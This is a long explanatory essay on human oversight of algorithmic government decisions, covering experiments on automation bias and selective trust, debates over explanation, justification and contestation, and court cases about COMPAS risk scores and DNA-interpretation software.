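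In more than 95 per cent of the systems studied, the AI advised on the whole question and a person then made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, giving the person and the AI the parts each did better. Their average result was positive (0.22), but with so little data it could easily be due to chance. At the benefits office, dividing the work this way might mean that software compares addresses across databases while caseworkers talk to the applicants whose records conflict.

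### Selective trust

Overseers may correct a system's errors when they affect some people but not others. Busuioc warned in 2020 that new biases could arise where officials interact with an algorithm's output. She later tested this in the Netherlands with Saar Alon-Barkat. In their first experiment, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told it came from an algorithm, others from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, though they may have deferred too much to both.

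In the second experiment, the researchers varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more willing to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert again made no significant difference.

Both experiments used members of the public. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did not find this selective pattern when they repeated the test with civil servants. They ran this test shortly after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, and they suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert. The work therefore does not prove that civil servants follow advice selectively, and any added alertness may not last.

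Selective trust is hard to see in an office's statistics. A caseworker who believes that people who move often are dishonest might ask some applicants for a lease but accept the score of 70 for those he distrusts. His override rate would look acceptable, even though the people he distrusts would not benefit from any of the overrides.

In the largest recent experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The professionals made decisions with advice from either a generic AI system that discriminated or one that the researchers had programmed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair system reduced bias by gender but not by nationality.

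The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. Its participants came from the relevant professions, which makes the result harder to dismiss than one from online volunteers. Overseers may miss discrimination because it is usually a pattern across many decisions, and someone who reads one recommendation at a time may see nothing wrong with any of them. An overseer at the benefits office could approve 300 investigations of recent immigrants, each with a plausible reason, without noticing that similar applicants born in the country had lower scores.

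In this experiment, changing the system had some effect, but human oversight did not. This suggests focusing efforts against discrimination on the scoring rule and on comparing results between groups. The nationality result suggests that a system built to be fair may not be enough either.

### Judges and child-welfare screeners

Experiments let researchers know which advice was wrong, but their participants don't have to live with the consequences of their decisions. Field studies have the opposite strengths and weaknesses.

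Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied judges in Virginia, who received a risk score when sentencing people for certain offences. The scores influenced the sentences, but the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were systematically lenient with young defendants, whom the score tended to rate as high-risk because of their age.

Under the four-outcome scheme, this looks like underreliance. But the judges may have understood the risk and thought young people less to blame for what they did. The scheme assumes that the person and the software have the same goal, but a score for reoffending measures only one of the things that matter in sentencing. Some overrides therefore account for what the score leaves out, without disputing its prediction. Counting them as mistakes would make judges seem worse at predicting than they are.

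In Dane County, Wisconsin, Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial of a pretrial score. The judge saw the score in a randomly chosen set of cases, so a difference between those cases and the rest could be attributed to the score. Overall, seeing it had little effect on the judge's decisions. If a score does not influence a judge, it creates no risk of automation bias but also provides no help. The result could differ in another court because so much depends on the individual judge.

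The most encouraging evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports about children's welfare to investigate. A technical fault caused the county's software to show them some miscalculated scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff were less likely to follow these scores than correct ones, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from the recommendation.

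This study avoids a difficulty that the benefits office had with its table, because the researchers could recalculate the scores and so knew which were wrong without waiting to see what happened to each child. Unlike most participants in experiments, the screeners could judge a case without relying on the score, because they knew what the caller had reported and could look up the family's records. They still followed some of the wrong scores, and they might have done worse if the fault had been subtler.

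### Oversight as an excuse

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that evidence suggests people can't do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore make faulty and controversial systems look legitimate without fixing them.

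The second flaw, which is the more original point, is that a human check can protect the people who chose the system from criticism. Suppose someone objects that the neural network the office plans to buy makes too many mistakes. The manager can reply that a caseworker will check every result, and the office buys it. When Ms A is wrongly investigated, the vendor can say that its product only gave advice, and the office can say that the caseworker should have caught the error. Ms A is no better off than if the software had acted alone.

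Green proposes *institutional oversight* in place of human oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

Green's argument depends on the first flaw, that people cannot oversee algorithms, and the evidence for that is mixed. Allegheny County's screeners did catch errors, and people improve on the AI when they are better at the task than it is. But Green's proposal does not require oversight to fail everywhere. If oversight works in some settings and fails in others, an agency has all the more reason to find out whether it works in its own before relying on a caseworker to catch mistakes.

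### What an overseer needs

Defenders of human oversight can reply that bad results often reflect bad working conditions, which an authority can change. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, takes a similar view. EDPS (2025) lists several wrong assumptions about human operators, namely that they know what to do, can do it and have "fitting intentions", and calls for stable, healthy and fair working conditions.

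Training is the usual remedy for the first of these. But in the apartment experiment, participants still trusted a price that was far too high after ten practice rounds with the real prices. General warnings about automation bias may help even less. Caseworkers would probably learn more from old files in which the system was wrong, especially if they had to find the error themselves. Training does little when a person's intentions are the problem, and it doesn't help at all if they have no evidence to judge by.

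Lack of time is a simpler problem. Green told the Financial Times that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule (reported in Hindi, *Green*, 2025). If it takes half an hour to compare an applicant's documents with the record, 500 files take 250 hours, or more than six weeks of one person's work. An office that allows only two minutes per file will let most errors through. Liu and Xu describe human control as the capacity to make informed choices within an adequate time.

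The caseworker also needs evidence that the system does not have. This seems to matter more than anything else on the list, since Allegheny's screeners had such evidence and most people in the experiments did not. If he has only the file the score was based on, he can only reweigh the same facts, and he may do that worse than the software. Ms A's lease would give him new evidence, but he may get it only if the office invites her to respond before it opens the investigation.

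Formal authority to overrule the system is not enough if using it is risky. If the caseworker clears someone whose claim turns out to be incorrect, his name is on the override and his manager will ask about it. If he follows the score and the office investigates an honest person, people will blame the computer or nobody will notice. And if every override requires a page of reasons while accepting a score takes one click, he will learn to accept the scores.

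Abolishing the written reasons would make favouritism easier, so it is better to ask for them both when a caseworker accepts a score and when they reject it. Busuioc divides accountability into information, explanation and the possibility of consequences. She argues that when people decide with an algorithm's help, scrutiny has to cover both the algorithm's output and its part in the human decision. The office could record the score, the decision and the evidence in each case, then review a random sample of both accepted and rejected scores. Caseworkers would then have to account for ignoring evidence such as a lease as much as for clearing a friend.

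### When overruling amounts to control

An office can test these arrangements by mixing 100 test files in with the real ones. In 20 of them, the score is wrong because of a false address that a caseworker could discover from the applicant's documents. If the staff reject 18 of the 20 wrong scores and only 2 of the 80 sound ones, the office has good evidence that their power to overrule gives them real control over errors of this kind. If they reject 4 of the 20 and 16 of the 80, they are rejecting a fifth of each, and the human check only adds delay. The office has to run the test under the normal workload, because people who know they are being watched and have extra time will do better than usual.

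Ms A's chances are good in an office that passes the test. The caseworker can see her lease, has time to read it and takes no special risk by believing it. If he corrects the address as well as the result, she will not be back on the list the next day. But he could still miss that the network treats immigrants more harshly, or that the threshold is too low. To find and fix those faults, someone has to examine the results of thousands of cases and have the power to change the rule.

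## What the person affected is owed

If a caseworker reads Ms A's lease and clears her, she has what she needs, but she may wonder whether she had a right to it or was just lucky. According to premise (1), she had a right to have the error corrected and to know the actual reasons for the decision. Some philosophers reply that people need good reasons, whether or not the decision was based on them. Others defend the demand for an explanation but disagree about who can make that demand.

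### Four things she might ask for

Someone in Ms A's position might want to know what caused the result, what reasons justify it, or how to get a different result. She might also want a hearing that can change the result. The benefits office could give her any one of these without the others.

Suppose the office truthfully tells her that the network gave her a score of 70 because her file combines late paperwork with a change of address. She now knows what caused the score, but not why people with these two signs deserve an investigation or whether correcting one entry would clear her. Nobody has to listen to her reply, either.

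The office could instead justify its decision by saying that it finds incorrect claims in 30 per cent of its investigations, compared with 3 per cent of all applications, and that it has a duty to protect public money. These are respectable reasons for investigating people with high scores, but the office could give the same reasons if the network had picked Ms A out because of her nationality.

It could also advise her to hand in her papers on time, which would lower her score to 30. Researchers call this kind of advice *algorithmic recourse*. The advice may help her next year, but it doesn't show her that the office has the wrong address.

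Finally, a caseworker with full power to clear her could invite her to an interview without telling her what is in the file. She might then bring payslips and bank statements but leave her lease at home, because it wouldn't occur to her that anyone doubts where she lives.

Premise (1) requires the causes and the hearing. Most of the philosophical objections are to the causes.

### The case for justification alone

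Babic and colleagues argue that people affected by automated decisions have a right to a justification rather than an explanation. They draw on a distinction in the philosophy of action between a *motivating reason*, which is what moved someone to act, and a *normative reason*, which counts in favour of the act. In their example, John fears he has caught a blood-borne disease and donates blood because the donation service will test it. His wish to find out explains what he did but doesn't justify it, since he puts other people at risk and his doctor could have tested him safely.

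Their argument has four premises:

(a) An explanation of a decision should supply the reasons that moved the decision-maker.

(b) Post-hoc methods such as LIME and SHAP cannot supply them.

(c) A justification needs only normative reasons, which people can give without knowing how a model works.

(d) People can trust something without understanding it.

They conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody can explain it. They still favour linear models and decision trees for critical decisions, but doubt that such models can replace the largest systems or handle images and text.

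The evidence on faithfulness mostly supports (b), with checked counterfactuals as the main exception. Premise (a) fits software badly because a network has no motives, as Babic and colleagues themselves point out. The office does have a motive for investigating Ms A, which is that she scored more than 40, and it can tell her so without explanation software. That answer is true but not much use to her, because she wants to know which facts produced the score.

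To illustrate (c), Babic and colleagues imagine a patient called Tom whom an algorithm has placed low in the queue for a kidney. He could not tell from a list of the model's inputs and weights whether this was fair. The people responsible should consider how much he needs the kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed and how he compares with the others in the queue. They would find it very hard to justify his place if the algorithm had put 50 white patients in their fifties and in poor health ahead of 50 healthy Black patients in their twenties, including Tom. Babic and colleagues want people to do this moral reasoning and are sceptical about automating it. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, similarly ask for an account of the norms and values behind a system, which they distinguish from generated text that rationalises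 a single result.

However, a justification often includes claims about causes. Babic and colleagues mention a possible commitment to keep race out of the decision about Tom, whatever the consequences. Nobody can assure him that the hospital has kept this commitment without finding out what affects the algorithm's results. A justification also has to get the facts right. A recent move is a reason to investigate Ms A only if she moved, so she cannot test the office's justification until she knows that it relies on a move.

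### Paracetamol and the red sports car

Premise (d) rests on the example of paracetamol, which millions of people take although scientists still don't fully understand how it relieves pain. According to Babic and colleagues, people trust such drugs because of clinical trials and the institutions that approve them, so trust does not require understanding.

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, contrasts AI decisions with a medical treatment that works for unknown reasons. Researchers can test the treatment in randomised trials, patients have good grounds to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients both want the patient to get well. Authorities that use AI to exercise power over people often lack all three advantages. Their predictions may be impossible to test in randomised trials, and their interests may conflict with those of the people they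 score.

A patient can also tell when paracetamol has failed, because the headache is still there, and can try something else. Ms A can't use the network's overall record to identify an error in her own case, because its reliability statistics are the same for all 500 people the office investigates, including the 350 who are honest.

Babic and colleagues also argue that understanding is not *sufficient* for trust either. They imagine a simple, transparent algorithm for allocating organs. It relies on legitimate factors, except that driving a red sports car reduces a patient's likelihood of a fair allocation by a tenth. Anyone who understood this algorithm would stop trusting it.

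The example is also a good argument for transparency. People rightly lose trust in the algorithm because they can read its absurd rule. If a neural network had learned the same rule, they might go on trusting it. Someone examining its results would notice the problem only if they thought to compare patients by the colour and type of their cars.

### Whether an appeal court is a good comparison

Babic and colleagues think authorities should be able to leave a network's inner workings unexamined, and that the best analogy comes from the law. In American federal courts, appeal judges generally accept the facts as the trial court found them and ask whether the trial judge made legal errors and gave sound reasons. They do not try to find out what actually led her to the decision. Even if they suspect that she favours the police because she used to be a prosecutor, they review the reasons in her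 opinion. Evidence of a bribe would be an exception.

But this works only because the trial judge's opinion fixes her reasons before the appeal, so the losing side knows what to attack. The network produced only a score of 70 for Ms A. If the office's lawyer writes a justification after she complains, he can choose whatever in her file sounds best. If she produces a receipt for her paperwork, he can switch to her change of address, and if she then produces her lease, he can point to a gap in her employment. Each might be a good reason to investigate somebody, but refuting them doesn't help Ms A because the decision never depended on them.

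Babic and colleagues concede that the comparison is imperfect, since an appeal re-examines an existing justification. They also object to authorities that change their rationale halfway. In their example, decision-makers in a flu outbreak adopt a policy of treating the sickest patients, then switch to treating the poorest when the results turn out to be racially unbalanced.

The analogy might hold if the office published its reasons before scoring anyone and dropped any investigation they did not cover. For example, it could say that it investigates people whose files contain two independent signs of error. Ms A could then hold the office to its reasons as firmly as a losing party holds a trial judge to hers. However, a readable rule would then decide which investigations go ahead, and the network would only suggest candidates, so this stricter form of justifiability is not much of an alternative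 to interpretability.

### Why accuracy is not enough

Some philosophers ask for even less than Babic and colleagues do. Alex London argues that doctors often don't know why treatments work, and that preferring an explainable system to a more accurate one can leave diseases undiagnosed. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma hold that doctors can rely on an AI system's results if a reliable process produces them. For Durán, reliability depends on expert knowledge as well as test scores. A system meant to detect criminality in photographs of faces wouldn't count as reliable however well it scored, because experts don't regard the shape of a face as evidence of crime.

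Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, first answers these philosophers by assuming, as they do, that outcomes are what matter. The relevant figure is then how often the final decision is right, and a person usually makes that decision. In one experiment he cites, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 86 per cent of the time. People who saw its advice were right 53.9 per cent of the time, compared with 55.5 per cent for people without it, because they usually kept their own answer when the AI disagreed. In another study, 181 professional recruiters put in less effort and did worse with a system that was 85 per cent accurate than with one that was 75 per cent accurate.

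The size of this problem varies. In the hotel-review experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, a less accurate AI helped people considerably. Explanations also wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Buijsman acknowledges that counterfactuals and lists of important inputs have brought little or no improvement in most experiments. He suspects that these methods never gave people real understanding, because the participants were no better at predicting the system's outputs. In the apartment experiment, though, the people who were best at predicting the model's outputs were not better at correcting its mistakes. Understanding may help in some tasks, as Buijsman hopes, but he has not shown that it does.

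His point about correcting mistakes afterwards is stronger. A person can accept every fact in the file and still object to the conclusion the authority drew from them. Suppose Ms A really had moved, but thought that moving house was a poor reason to suspect anyone. She could make that argument only if she knew that the move had counted against her. She could not learn this from a list of the data in her file and the network's error rate.

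Buijsman thinks somebody must be able to explain the *decision*, even if the AI system itself is not explainable, and that authorities can arrange this by changing what they use AI for. At one health insurer, software automatically pays claims that score high enough. An employee assesses the rest without AI assistance, so a person can always explain a rejection. The benefits office could do the same by letting the network clear most applicants and having a caseworker read the remaining files without seeing the scores. The caseworker would open an investigation only if he could state his own reasons.

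Ms A would then get real reasons from someone who could discuss them with her. But she might wait longer for her money than the people the network cleared, and nobody could explain why it had selected her file for extra scrutiny. Buijsman's arrangement therefore works best when extra scrutiny does the person little harm, and the authority still has to check whether the network selects some groups more often than others.

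### Personal agency and public power

In a 2022 paper, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on *informed self-advocacy*, a person's ability to represent their own interests to institutions that have power over them. As Buijsman describes her argument, people need to know the rules so they can plan their lives around them, and they need to be able to hold someone to account for mistakes or unfair treatment. Knowing the rules would help Ms A avoid an investigation next year, and knowing why she was investigated this year would let her trace the investigation to a clerk's error. On this view, it matters that she can do these things herself, even if an efficient office would have found the error without her.

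An alternative to explaining individual results is to publish general information about a system, such as its goals, error rates and biases. This would help people who want to protest against the system as a whole, but Buijsman, who has proposed such a scheme, concedes that it would leave them poorly equipped to challenge a decision about themselves.

Lazar is more concerned with the public than with the individual. In his view, those who exercise power over others need more than good results, because even a wise and benign dictator, he writes, is still a dictator. They must also stay within limits, follow proper procedures and have the community's authorisation. The community can't tell whether they meet these conditions unless they can explain how they decide. A justification is therefore not enough, because it shows only that a decision was good, not how the authority reached it or whether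 it had the right to make it.

He also compares a community that relies on opaque systems to someone who bases every decision on a horoscope and happens to do well. He argues that this person has less control over their own life than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right.

Lazar's argument gives the public a strong claim to an explanation and Ms A a weaker one. He thinks an authority owes this duty mainly to the political community and can often fulfil it by explaining the decision system as a whole. Where publishing the details would let people cheat, the authority may explain them to the public's representatives instead. The benefits office could therefore satisfy much of what Lazar requires by briefing a parliamentary committee in private, even if it told Ms A nothing. Vredenburgh's argument covers this gap, and Lazar describes the two arguments as complementary.

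### The charge of a double standard

Human decision-makers are opaque too. A judge may not know why she believed one witness over another, and her written opinion may be a rationalisation. In 2019 John Zerilli and colleagues asked whether people who call for transparent algorithms apply a double standard. Babic and colleagues make a similar point, comparing the human mind to a black box.

Lazar replies that the explanations he wants do not require mind reading. A judge can state which procedure she followed, what evidence she used, what rationale she applied and whether she treated like cases alike. Other people can check most of this, and he believes institutions could answer the same questions about algorithms. His reply removes the double standard by applying the same requirement to human and algorithmic decisions. That requirement is less demanding than it sounds, since an authority could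 answer many of these questions about a network that nobody understands.

Giving reasons also exposes a judge to challenge. Suppose she keeps Mr B in jail because he has two prior offences, and his lawyer proves that another man committed one of them. She has to reconsider or give a new reason, which the lawyer can also challenge. If a SHAP chart shows that the two offences contributed most to Mr B's risk score and his lawyer proves the same error, the chart doesn't oblige anyone to reconsider the decision or give a new reason for it.

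One judge's hidden prejudice affects the people who appear before her, but Lazar points out that the head of the company behind COMPAS could affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to use a different measure of fairness. A judge who relies on a score also adds the software's opacity to her own. In *AI and Transparency in Judicial Decision Making*, Dancy and Zalnieriute (2026) draw on interviews with judges and lawyers to conclude that relying on predictive AI is not always compatible with the transparency that keeps judges accountable.

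The charge succeeds if "the actual reasons" in premise (1) means a complete causal history of the decision, because no judge has ever supplied one and it would be unfair to demand it only from software. A more reasonable reading is that the authority must state the facts and the standard it relied on and be bound by them. If Ms A disproves one of the facts, the investigation has to end unless the remaining facts are enough under the same standard.

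A justification that a lawyer invents afterwards fails this test because the decision does not depend on it. The four-line table passes. Ms A's two counterfactuals also pass, provided the office agrees to drop the case if she disproves either entry. Premise (1) is easier to defend in this form, and it allows some explanations made after the fact.

### The right to contest

The reasons an office gives for a decision bind it only if someone can enforce them. In 2021 the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argued that the United States should give people an individual right to contest AI decisions. They modelled it on due process, the constitutional principle that the government must follow fair procedures before taking away a person's liberty or property. The right would exist alongside regulators' checks on whole systems.

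Kaminski and Urban distinguish versions of the right by whether they set precise rules or broad standards, and by whether they are mainly procedural or also give people substantive rights. A precise rule might require the benefits office to answer Ms A within 14 days, whereas a broad standard might require a fair review within a reasonable time. Under a purely procedural right, the office could hear her, follow every step and still change nothing. A substantive right might require it to delete any address it cannot verify.

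An explanation of Ms A's score would only partly help her exercise this right. Buijsman cites Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm, who list four things a person might contest: the data, bias, the system's performance, and the part it played in the decision. To dispute the data, Ms A needs to see the entries and have a way to prove them wrong. To show bias, she needs the results for other groups of applicants, which an explanation of her own score would not include. She also needs the network's error rates and a record of what the caseworker did with the score. Even with all this, she may have to give up if the office withholds her money during the review, or if the reviewer is the caseworker who opened the investigation.

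Much of this has to be in place before anyone complains. *Enabling contestation*, a dissertation about AI in the courts, warns that a developer's trade secrets or safety concerns could block an explanation when a person asks for one. It recommends that courts adopt technical and organisational measures while they develop a system, so that the right to an explanation becomes a design requirement. A benefits office's contract with its vendor could allow staff to rerun any file with corrected data and require the system to log every score. If the office asks for these terms only after Ms A complains, the vendor can refuse.

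### Explanations and the wish to appeal

People who receive explanations might be less likely to use a right to contest decisions. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group received an explanation of how the AI worked, another received an explanation of how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received none. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, from UCD Smurfit School, gives the main results on scales of one to seven.

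| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached the recommendation) |

Explanations raised confidence in the process's reliability from well below the midpoint of the scale to just above it. The average intention to appeal fell but stayed above the midpoint. The researchers traced most of the effect on trust to a feeling that the process was fair and, above all, to a feeling of respect, which accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the effect.

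Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, thinks explanations show people that the court respects their need to understand a decision that affects them. If the ruling is sound and the explanation is true, fewer appeals would be good for everyone, since a person who understands why they lost can avoid the cost of a hopeless appeal. Babic and colleagues also cite respect for the person as one reason to give justifications.

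They also mention that explanations can serve to placate people and suppress criticism. The Dublin results are compatible with this too. A general account of how an AI system works contains no information about whether the system was right in a particular case, yet such an account lowered people's intention to appeal almost as much as an account of the recommendation did. An unfaithful explanation could presumably convey as much respect as a faithful one, and it would then discourage people from using the hearing they should have under premise (1).

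We cannot tell from the averages which effect is stronger, because the average intention to appeal can fall whether an explanation soothes people or informs them. Suppose 1,000 people lose their cases, 900 rightly and 100 wrongly, and half of each group would appeal without an explanation. If a soothing explanation reduces both rates to 40 per cent, the courts receive 100 fewer appeals, but ten more wrong rulings go unchallenged. An informative explanation might instead reduce the rate to 35 per cent among those who rightly lost and raise it to 70 per cent among those who wrongly lost. The courts would then receive 115 fewer appeals, and 20 more wrong rulings would be challenged.

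To tell these effects apart, researchers would have to vary whether the ruling was correct and whether the explanation was faithful, then see who appealed. Real cases would be better than hypothetical ones, because people who only imagine losing a case don't risk their money or liberty. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) found no study of how AI-assisted case handling in the UK justice system affected the people whose cases were handled.

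## Risk scores and software evidence in criminal justice

Defendants have asked courts for the formulas behind risk-scoring software, which predicts whether a person will offend again, and forensic software, which links a person to traces from a crime scene. Judges have disagreed about how much the defence may see.

### What COMPAS is

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016), in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, describes it as a tool that Northpointe (now Equivant) designed to help corrections departments place, manage and treat offenders. It draws on the person's criminal file and an interview. The report uses three bars to rate the risk of misconduct before trial, of any reoffending and of violent reoffending, each from one to ten. A separate part covers needs such as housing, work and treatment for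 drug use.

According to Northpointe's guide, the risk scores depend largely on criminal history and make limited use of facts that can change, such as criminal associates. Northpointe treats the weights as a trade secret. The scores compare a person with a group, which can produce odd labels. Wisconsin's corrections department warns that someone who is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age and has failed on supervision will get a medium or high score for violence, even with no violent offence on record.

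Wisconsin chose COMPAS for its corrections officers statewide in 2012, New York has used it for people on probation, and courts elsewhere use it for bail and parole. Its secrecy is unusual. Garrett and Rudin point out that government agencies develop and use most risk tools, and that the vast majority show how they score each factor. New Mexico, for example, adopted a worksheet that gives a maximum of 13 points for the risk of new criminal activity. Mr B, the invented 22-year-old defendant, would get two points for his age. If a clerk wrongly recorded another pending charge against him, he would get three more, and his lawyer could see that they came from that charge.

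### What the judge may not know

The COMPAS score does not include the seriousness of the current offence. Judges have to combine the two themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this. Suppose the police accuse Mr B of a savage beating and his score is 4. A judge who thinks the score already reflects the beating may release him too readily.

New Mexico's worksheet also leaves out the current charge, but a judge can see that it isn't on the page. Northpointe could prevent this mistake with COMPAS by telling judges clearly which facts the score uses, without making the whole formula readable.

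Rudin's other practical concern is typing errors. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs. If staff get each input wrong 1 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error on a form is

1 − 0.99^130 ≈ 0.73.

About 73 per cent of forms would contain a mistake, compared with about 3 per cent for a rule list that needs only age, sex and the number of prior offences.

The 1 per cent figure is an assumption, and errors will affect fewer forms if careless staff make several on the same one. Some inputs may also matter only for the needs assessment, so an error in them would not change the risk score. But Rudin reports that typing errors have sometimes determined bail decisions, and court records can be much worse than her example assumes. Virginia's sentencing commission reported in 2021 that 49 per cent of the drug cases it examined did not record the type of drug,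 and 45 per cent of all cases did not record the defendant's sex.

Staff can also choose the wrong version of the software. According to Garrett and Rudin, Broward County apparently used the COMPAS parole score for years to assess people awaiting trial, although Northpointe had a separate pretrial score. If so, the well-known accuracy comparisons that use Broward's records tested COMPAS on a task for which Northpointe had designed a different score.

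### The Loomis case

Prosecutors in Wisconsin believed Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting and charged him with five offences. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other three on the understanding that the judge could still consider them at sentencing.

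The report for the sentencing hearing included a COMPAS assessment, with high scores on all three risk measures, and a warning that such scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor still used the scores in arguing for a sentence. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a "high risk to the community". The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history on supervision and the risk assessment, and imposed a total of six years in confinement and five on supervision.

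Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that the use of COMPAS had violated his right to due process in three ways:

- He had a right to a sentence based on accurate information, but could not check the score's accuracy because the formula was secret.
- He had a right to an individual sentence, but the score described a group.
- The score took his sex into account.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. Loomis had based his accuracy argument on cases in which judges used reports that the defendant never saw. Bradley replied that Loomis had the same report as the judge. The report listed 21 questions about his record with the answers, so he could correct any that were wrong, and he could use other evidence to argue that the scores were too high. He could therefore challenge the facts, but not how COMPAS weighted them.

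The court held that a judge may consider a group-based score when sentencing an individual, as long as the score does not determine the sentence. It expected judges to depart from the score where appropriate, as corrections staff do. The corrections department predicts that its staff will disagree with the score in about 10 per cent of cases.

The workings of COMPAS were so secret that nobody in court could settle how it took sex into account. Loomis thought it might treat being male as a risk factor in itself, while the state said it only compared men with other men. The court nevertheless decided that using sex made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on his sex when sentencing him.

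The court set limits on the use of COMPAS. A judge may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and they may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any sentencing report with a COMPAS assessment must state these limits and warn the judge that:

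- Northpointe has kept secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies raise the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- COMPAS uses a national comparison group, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
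- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

All seven justices supported the result, according to Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). Chief Justice Roggensack added that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to explain the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also complained that her colleagues had refused a brief from Northpointe, even though they had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, according to Wikipedia's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

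Loomis lost largely because the sentencing judge said afterwards that he would have given the same sentence without COMPAS. The judge said the score reinforced his own view that Loomis was unlikely to do well on supervision. But the 21 questions included how often Loomis had returned to custody while on parole (five times or more) and how often he had been charged or arrested again on probation (four times). The score had probably counted history the judge had already considered, so it offered less independent support than it seemed to. Without the weights, the judge could not tell how much less. The warnings don't solve this problem, because a judge who knows the formula is secret still doesn't know how far to discount the score.

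### Software that interprets mixed DNA

A sample from a door handle or a gun may contain DNA from several people, and analysts often can't separate them by eye. Programs for *probabilistic genotyping* compare two explanations of such a sample. In *People v. Collins*, a New York case from 2015 that Garrett and Rudin describe, the prosecution's expert wanted to tell the jury that

P(DNA results if Collins and two unknown people contributed) / P(DNA results if three unknown people contributed) = 972,000.

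This number is a *likelihood ratio*. It multiplies the odds, based on the other evidence, that Collins contributed to the DNA, so it is not itself the odds that the DNA is his. If the other evidence left a million other people who were each as likely as he was to have contributed, his starting odds would be 1 to 1,000,000, and multiplying them by 972,000 would give slightly less than even odds. The ratio also assumes exactly three contributors, a number that someone has to choose. In 2016 a panel of presidential science advisers found this kind of software valid only for a narrow range of samples, with three contributors of whom the smallest supplied 20 per cent of the DNA.

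The program in the *Collins* case was the Forensic Statistical Tool, developed by New York City's Office of the Chief Medical Examiner. The judge excluded its results, partly because the office would not let defence experts use it to test their own theories. Other New York courts admitted the tool's results. In 2016 a federal judge in another case ordered the office to disclose the source code. Experts who examined the code found serious flaws, including in how the program grouped people by race, and the office stopped using it. In 2019 a New York trial judge ruled that relying on the tool had been an error, and suggested a review of the convictions that had resulted from its use.

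Courts have reached different conclusions about similar programs from private companies:

| Case | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Foley* (2012) | Pennsylvania appeal court | Refused to let independent scientists review the software |
| *Pickett* (2021) | New Jersey appeal court | Ordered disclosure of the source code, with protection for the vendor's secrets |
| *Wakefield* (2022) | New York's highest court | Accepted the evidence without disclosure |

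In *Foley*, the court reasoned that nobody could market the software if it were available for free. In *Wakefield*, the judges agreed that the developer's involvement in many of the studies of its own product was a legitimate concern, but thought the evidence of reliability and scientists' acceptance of the method outweighed it.

The New York City episode is strong evidence against secrecy, because the experts found the flaws only after they saw the code. It is weaker evidence for interpretable models, because disclosure was enough to expose the problems. The Forensic Statistical Tool was an ordinary program that the city refused to show anyone, and as Garrett and Rudin say, nobody had designed it to be uninterpretable.

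### The right to a glass box

Garrett and Rudin go beyond disclosure and propose a right to a *glass box*, a system that shows the defence which factors it used in a case and how it combined them. The prosecution or police could use a black box only if the government justified it with strong evidence. Garrett and Rudin base this right on three parts of US law.

One argument for a right to "glass box" software, whose reasoning people can inspect, rests on the right to a fair trial. Under *Brady v. Maryland*, prosecutors must hand over evidence that helps the defence, including evidence that undermines a prosecution witness. Defendants also have a right to effective lawyers and to confront the witnesses against them. If an expert presents a result that she can't explain, the defence lawyer has little to cross-examine her about. This argument is persuasive, but it goes further than *Brady*.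 Prosecutors can't hand over an account of a neural network's reasoning if nobody has one, so a right to a glass box would require the government to choose a different system, not just to disclose its records.

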